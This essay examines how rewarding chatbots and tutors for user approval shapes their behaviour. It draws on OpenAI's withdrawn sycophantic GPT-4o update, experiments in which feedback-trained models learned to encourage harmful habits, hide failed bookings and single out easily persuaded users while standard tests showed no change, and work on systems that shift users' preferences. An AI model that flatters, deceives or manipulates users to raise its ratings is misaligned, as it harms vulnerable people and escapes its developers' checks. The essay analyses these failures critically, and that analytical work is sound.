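Macina and colleagues say that language-model students lack the feelings, working memory and developing misconceptions of human learners. Their simulated student has real weaknesses in maths, an advantage over a model that only pretends to be confused. But it is also unusually obliging. It is told that it will face a test and that it is best to cooperate with the teacher, and it can't leave the conversation, which only the tutor or the length limit can end.

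PEARL's simulated students are more varied. They differ in traits such as perseverance and attention, and sometimes wander off topic. Still, only 2.9% of their replies showed frustration or loss of interest, or roughly one reply in every five conversations of around seven rounds. Two older simulators from other projects produced no such replies. A tutor trained with these simulators has little chance to learn how to calm an upset student.

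Experts who compared PEARL's simulated replies with real ones identified the real student 61.8% of the time, not far above chance. But *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a survey by Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), argues that a simulator used to judge teaching must also respond to different kinds of help as real learners do. EDUARDO's student improved by almost the same amount whether or not its tutor had the gates, which is some reason to doubt that it responds as a real learner would.

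Much of the field relies on weaker evidence than a learning test. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues classified, 77 evaluated the quality of teaching, but only 10 measured learning in people, and only one tested whether the learning lasted or transferred to new material. Many of the other studies never set out to measure learning, so these figures don't mean that those studies failed. Adak and colleagues still conclude from controlled studies with real students, including the Taipei trial, that language-model tutors can teach. But the benefits depend on the tutor's design and whether students engage with it. In one long-term study, access to Khan Academy's tutor, Khanmigo, didn't by itself lead to much real tutoring.

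Real students can also get the answer elsewhere. In the Turkish experiment, a teacher and another staff member made sure that nobody opened other websites, but a student at home whose tutor keeps asking questions can give the same exercise to an ordinary chatbot. The tutor's refusal to give the answer then does nothing for the student's learning, and the student may not come back. A more realistic simulation would let the student quit, as Zhai and colleagues' did, and make quitting more likely as frustration grew. Estimating that likelihood would require records of real students, because a language model's guesses about when a child gives up can't replace them.

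Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026), in *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, trained an agent to decide when students could use a chatbot, without changing the chatbot itself. The agent's reward was based on theories about productive struggle, mental load and people's awareness of their own thinking. In a laboratory study of 105 university-level students doing a reading comprehension task, those with timed access scored higher on the final test than those with unrestricted access. They also judged their own performance more accurately, which the students in Turkey had failed to do. Exploratory comparisons with students who had no chatbot suggested that timed access reduced errors and time on the task.

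An agent that only decides when to unlock the chatbot has fewer ways to exploit its reward, since it can't flatter the student or write the answer itself. The chatbot can still do both once it is unlocked. Outside a laboratory, a student who is locked out of one chatbot can usually use a different one.

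## Chatbots rewarded by users' approval

The ordinary chatbots available to students have learned partly from what their users like. ChatGPT's users can give any reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and these ratings are easy to collect and arrive within seconds. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how these ratings became part of the reward.

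### How the ratings entered the reward

During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each of the model's replies on whether it is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written principles for its models, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals matter, as they do in SmartTutor's reward.

The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. The update also changed other things, including memory and data freshness. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

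An invented example shows how this can happen. Someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can be honest or flattering:

| Reply | Quality | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If w is the weight on approval and 1 − w the weight on quality, the honest reply's advantage is 0.2(1 − w) − 0.4w, or 0.2 − 0.6w. The honest reply scores higher as long as w is below one third. Suppose w starts at 0 and two changes each move 0.2 of the weight from quality to approval. With either change alone, the honest reply still scores higher by 0.08, so a developer who tested the changes one at a time would find nothing wrong. With both, the flattering reply scores higher by 0.04.

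OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Training the same update without the new ratings signal would show how much of the flattery it caused.

The update flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Approval is a poor proxy even for mood, because an angry person may give a thumbs-up to a reply that makes them angrier.

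### Why the tests missed it

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, or this kind of flattery and excessive agreement. The company also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who had the update seemed to like it.

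That comparison couldn't have revealed the problem, because it relied on much the same measure as the new reward, and people will probably like a model that has learned to please them. The Spanish-teaching robot's trial had the same weakness.

The best warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

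OpenAI then changed its review process so that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch even when users' ratings look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some updates early.

OpenAI also planned to change the reward. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its shorter account from the week it withdrew the update, says that the update focused too much on short-term feedback and that the company would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

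### Approval comes before the results

The timing of approval matters even more for a coach than for a general chatbot. Someone who asks whether to drop a course or send a furious message to a colleague can rate the answer immediately, but may not know for weeks whether the advice was good. People can also be wrong about how much they have learned, as students in the Harvard physics classes were.

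Records of real conversations suggest that opinions do change later. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that a conversation might distort users' view of reality, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occur in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations, depending on the type, which would be roughly 150 to 1,500 in this dataset. The rates were much higher for personal subjects such as relationships.

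The Decoder reports that conversations with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up ratings than average. They received fewer than average when there were signs that the user had acted on what the chatbot said. A model rewarded for ratings given before users act would therefore learn to have more of these risky conversations.

The reversal may be weaker than it looks, because users who come back to complain reveal that they followed the advice, while those who were happy with the outcome may never mention it. But even if only some users changed their minds, a rating given on the spot couldn't have captured their regret.

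### Approval as the whole reward

In GPT-4o's training, approval was one signal among several. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when it is the entire reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already gone through safety training, and used simulated users:

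1. The model replies to simulated users in a range of situations.
2. Another language model plays the users and rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The program treats the top sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training makes replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second group less likely.
5. The updated model starts again, until the ratings stop rising.

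The researchers used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds. At first, all the simulated users gave ratings that the model could exploit.

| Setting | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations about a harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
| Booking a ticket when the booking system fails | Hide the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on whether to try something risky | Leave out the drawbacks |
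| Questions about politics | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model had rarely shown most of them. They also appeared in a different family of models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Not everyone who talks about a harmful habit wants encouragement, so Williams and colleagues divided the users in the therapy-like setting into two groups. The background notes described the first group as dependent on the chatbot or easily convinced, and these users rewarded encouragement. The others could make up their own minds and preferred sound advice. Even when the first group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage the habit in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

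Simple arithmetic explains why a small minority is enough. Suppose encouragement raises a susceptible user's rating by g points and lowers anyone else's by l points. If the model can't tell users apart and a share p of them is susceptible, encouragement pays only when:

p × g > (1 − p) × l

If 2% of users are susceptible, encouraging everyone raises the model's average reward only if the gain from each susceptible user is more than 49 times the loss from each of the others. But if the model can recognise susceptible users, it can encourage only them and lose nothing with the rest, so encouragement raises its average reward however few of them there are.

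The model learned to identify easily convinced users by their favourite colour when that was the only difference in the notes. In another version, both groups began with identical messages, so only the rest of the conversation could reveal who was susceptible. The model then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. It often misjudged people, so some users who would have preferred good advice didn't get it. A coach that remembers earlier sessions would have more evidence of who is susceptible.

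### Safeguards that worked only partly

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety training into each round, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training. That often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

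Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after training. When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were the same as the original model's, presumably because the test questions didn't resemble those users' messages. Adding safety training improved the scores without making the therapy-like conversations much safer. An average over all users can hide this harm, so a developer would need to check conversations with vulnerable users separately.

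Asking the model for its reasons wouldn't have solved the problem either. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user's wellbeing. This reasoning may not reflect how the model chose its reply, but a reviewer who looked only for concern about wellbeing would often have found it.

The experiment shows what can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. The researchers chose the 2% figure, which isn't an estimate of how many real people would reward harmful advice. The booking system always failed, and people who took risks in the advice setting had a good experience, which improved their later ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. They also mention that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on platforms known to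 train on forms of user feedback. This fits their findings but doesn't establish that the training was responsible.

### Raising the score by changing the person

So far, the chatbots have exploited preferences that users already had. Over a longer period, a coach can also change those preferences so that the person becomes easier to please. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this mathematically. The reward for an action depends on θ (theta), which stands for the person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each action can change θ as well as the situation. If the system simply adds up the ratings as they come in, its total is:

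R(action 1, judged by θ₁) + R(action 2, judged by θ₂) + …

The later judges are partly the system's own work.

The main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to like them if he did. The system loses 100 points for showing him the first one, but this changes his preferences, so each later one earns 100. The total for n conspiracy theories is therefore 100 × (n − 2). If showing him nothing earns 0, the system does worse by showing them for one step, breaks even over two and gains from the third step onwards. After ten steps it has earned 800, although under Bob's original preferences the same ten steps would score −1,000.

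Coaching can follow the same pattern. In this invented example, a student asks a writing coach for honest criticism. One session of praise is enough to make the student want reassurance from then on. The student rates each session out of 10:

| What the student wants | Rating for criticism | Rating for praise |
|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 7 | 5 |
| Reassurance | 2 | 9 |

Criticism earns more in a single session. Over ten sessions, constant criticism earns 10 × 7 = 70, while constant praise earns 5 + 9 × 9 = 86. The coach therefore gives up two points in the first session in order to gain two in each of the later ones. All the ratings are sincere, and by the end the student is satisfied. Whether the coach did well depends on which preferences count:

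| Preferences used to judge all ten sessions | Constant criticism | Constant praise |
|---|---|---|
| Those the student has at each session | 70 | 86 |
| Those the student had at the start | 70 | 50 |
| Those the student has at the end | 70 | 90 |

No amount of extra data on the student's ratings can settle which row is the right one.

### Would a longer or shorter horizon help?

A coach that considered only the current session would choose criticism here. But short horizons cause other problems. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more clicks now but later makes people trust the recommendations less. Only a system that looks further ahead can learn to avoid it. The flattering GPT-4o update may have been a similar case, since OpenAI blamed a focus on short-term feedback.

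So OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction could discourage advice that people later regret, but it could also encourage the model to change what people want, because the model would have more time to gain reward from the change. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases with two sets of preferences and a permanent change from one to the other. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system with a long enough horizon will bring about the change. The student's average is 9 after the change and 7 without it, so the condition holds.

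Scoring every session by the student's original preferences would remove the tutor's incentive to lower the student's standards. But a student who started out wanting reassurance would get nothing else, because by those preferences ten sessions of praise score 90 and ten of criticism only 20. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging unhealthy thoughts because its user agreed with them when the chatbot learned his preferences. People often go to a teacher or a therapist because they hope to change, so banning all influence would defeat that purpose.

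The researchers compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences count. Each either allowed influence that people might reasonably object to or was too cautious to be very useful. The most cautious one accepts a policy only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as having no system at all, and in Bob's case only doing nothing meets that standard.

For the writing coach, the rule could oddly reject the constant criticism the student originally asked for and accept constant praise. If working without a coach is worth 3 points a session whatever the student wants, it is worth 30 over ten sessions. Constant criticism fails the test because the student who wants reassurance scores it at 20. Constant praise passes because both of its scores, 50 and 90, are above 30.

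### Four weeks with a chatbot

Ratings measure what people think of a chatbot's replies, not how their lives are going. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), a study by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, measured four outcomes closer to wellbeing: loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. The study followed 981 people for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages.

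The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither assignment had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes, although the conversations differed. With about 327 people for each type of interaction, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations between two types, so it could have missed smaller differences. All nine combinations involved a chatbot, so the study couldn't show whether people would have been better off without one.

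People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. This result sounds the most alarming, but the amount of use wasn't randomised. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, lonely people may have used the chatbot more, or a bad month may have caused both. People who trusted the chatbot more, or were more attracted to it as a companion, also tended to depend on it more, and the cause is uncertain there too.

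*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) did include a group without a chatbot. For 21 days, 183 people either talked to Replika, a companion app, or played word games. Overall, the app had no significant effect on their social health. This is mildly reassuring, but a study of this size could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, and three weeks is a short time for friendships to weaken.

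These results are a strong argument against using time spent with the chatbot as a measure of wellbeing, since the heaviest users were doing worst. But they don't justify reducing the chatbot's reward when people use it heavily. If loneliness leads people to talk to the chatbot, such a penalty would train it to discourage those who most need company from using it, without making them less lonely.

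### Aiming at long-term wellbeing

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, to avoid relying only on whether people liked an answer in the moment. Its 2026 statements put more emphasis on safeguards. *An update on our mental health-related work*, which OpenAI published in February 2026, says that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. It mentions parental controls, advice from a Council on Well-Being and AI, and a planned feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. The company has also added reminders to take a break. These features can protect people whatever the reward favours, but they don't change what the model learns to say.

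On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes an experiment that mixed a small amount of data on beneficial traits into a model's reinforcement learning. The model became more truthful and more open to correction. It also did better on dozens of other evaluations, including some on mental health. This is encouraging because the improvement extended to areas the training hadn't covered. But as with PEARL's score for emotional support, a good result on such an evaluation doesn't show that users feel better six months later.

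A more direct approach would be to ask people a month later whether the advice had helped, but the answers would be slow to arrive and probably biased. Suppose a coach helps 900 of 1,000 users and harms the other 100. If 20% of the first group and 5% of the second reply, 180 of the 185 answers (97%) will be favourable, although only 90% of users benefited. A coach could raise the figure by driving away unhappy users. If the coach had lowered someone's standards in the meantime, as the writing coach did, a late answer would be no more reliable than an early one.

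### Who decides what is good for the user?

There is also a moral objection to rewarding wellbeing instead of approval. The developer has to decide what counts as a good life and sometimes let the chatbot act against the user's requests. Many people would resent a company doing that, especially if they couldn't see it happening. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that no single default could suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week.

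But giving people whatever they ask for isn't neutral either, as an example from Carroll and colleagues shows. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to order fast food anyway. She may have changed her mind for good reasons, or she may just have had a long day. The assistant must either override what she wants now or break a promise she wanted it to keep.

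The objection is much weaker when the coach pursues a goal the user has chosen. A maths tutor that won't give away the answer is still helping a student who wants to learn, and the student can see what it is doing. The objection is stronger when a coach has concluded, without saying so, that the student would be happier with easier work. OpenAI made a similar distinction in its August 2025 post, writing that ChatGPT should guide people through personal challenges without deciding for them.

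That line is hard to build into a reward, because guidance can be manipulative too. In the reasoning that Williams and colleagues examined, the model was often willing to deceive users, supposedly for their own good. A reward that counts only how well people end up would score an honest argument and an equally effective trick the same, so honesty would need a separate rule.

Letting users adjust the chatbot, as OpenAI proposes, gives them more say, but the people most attached to flattery may be the most likely to choose it. A coach could instead ask Alice, on a calm day, how hard it should be to reverse her instructions. She might choose a one-hour wait before it helps her order fast food. She would make both decisions, but the developer would still have to decide what the coach should do if she asked it to cancel the wait.
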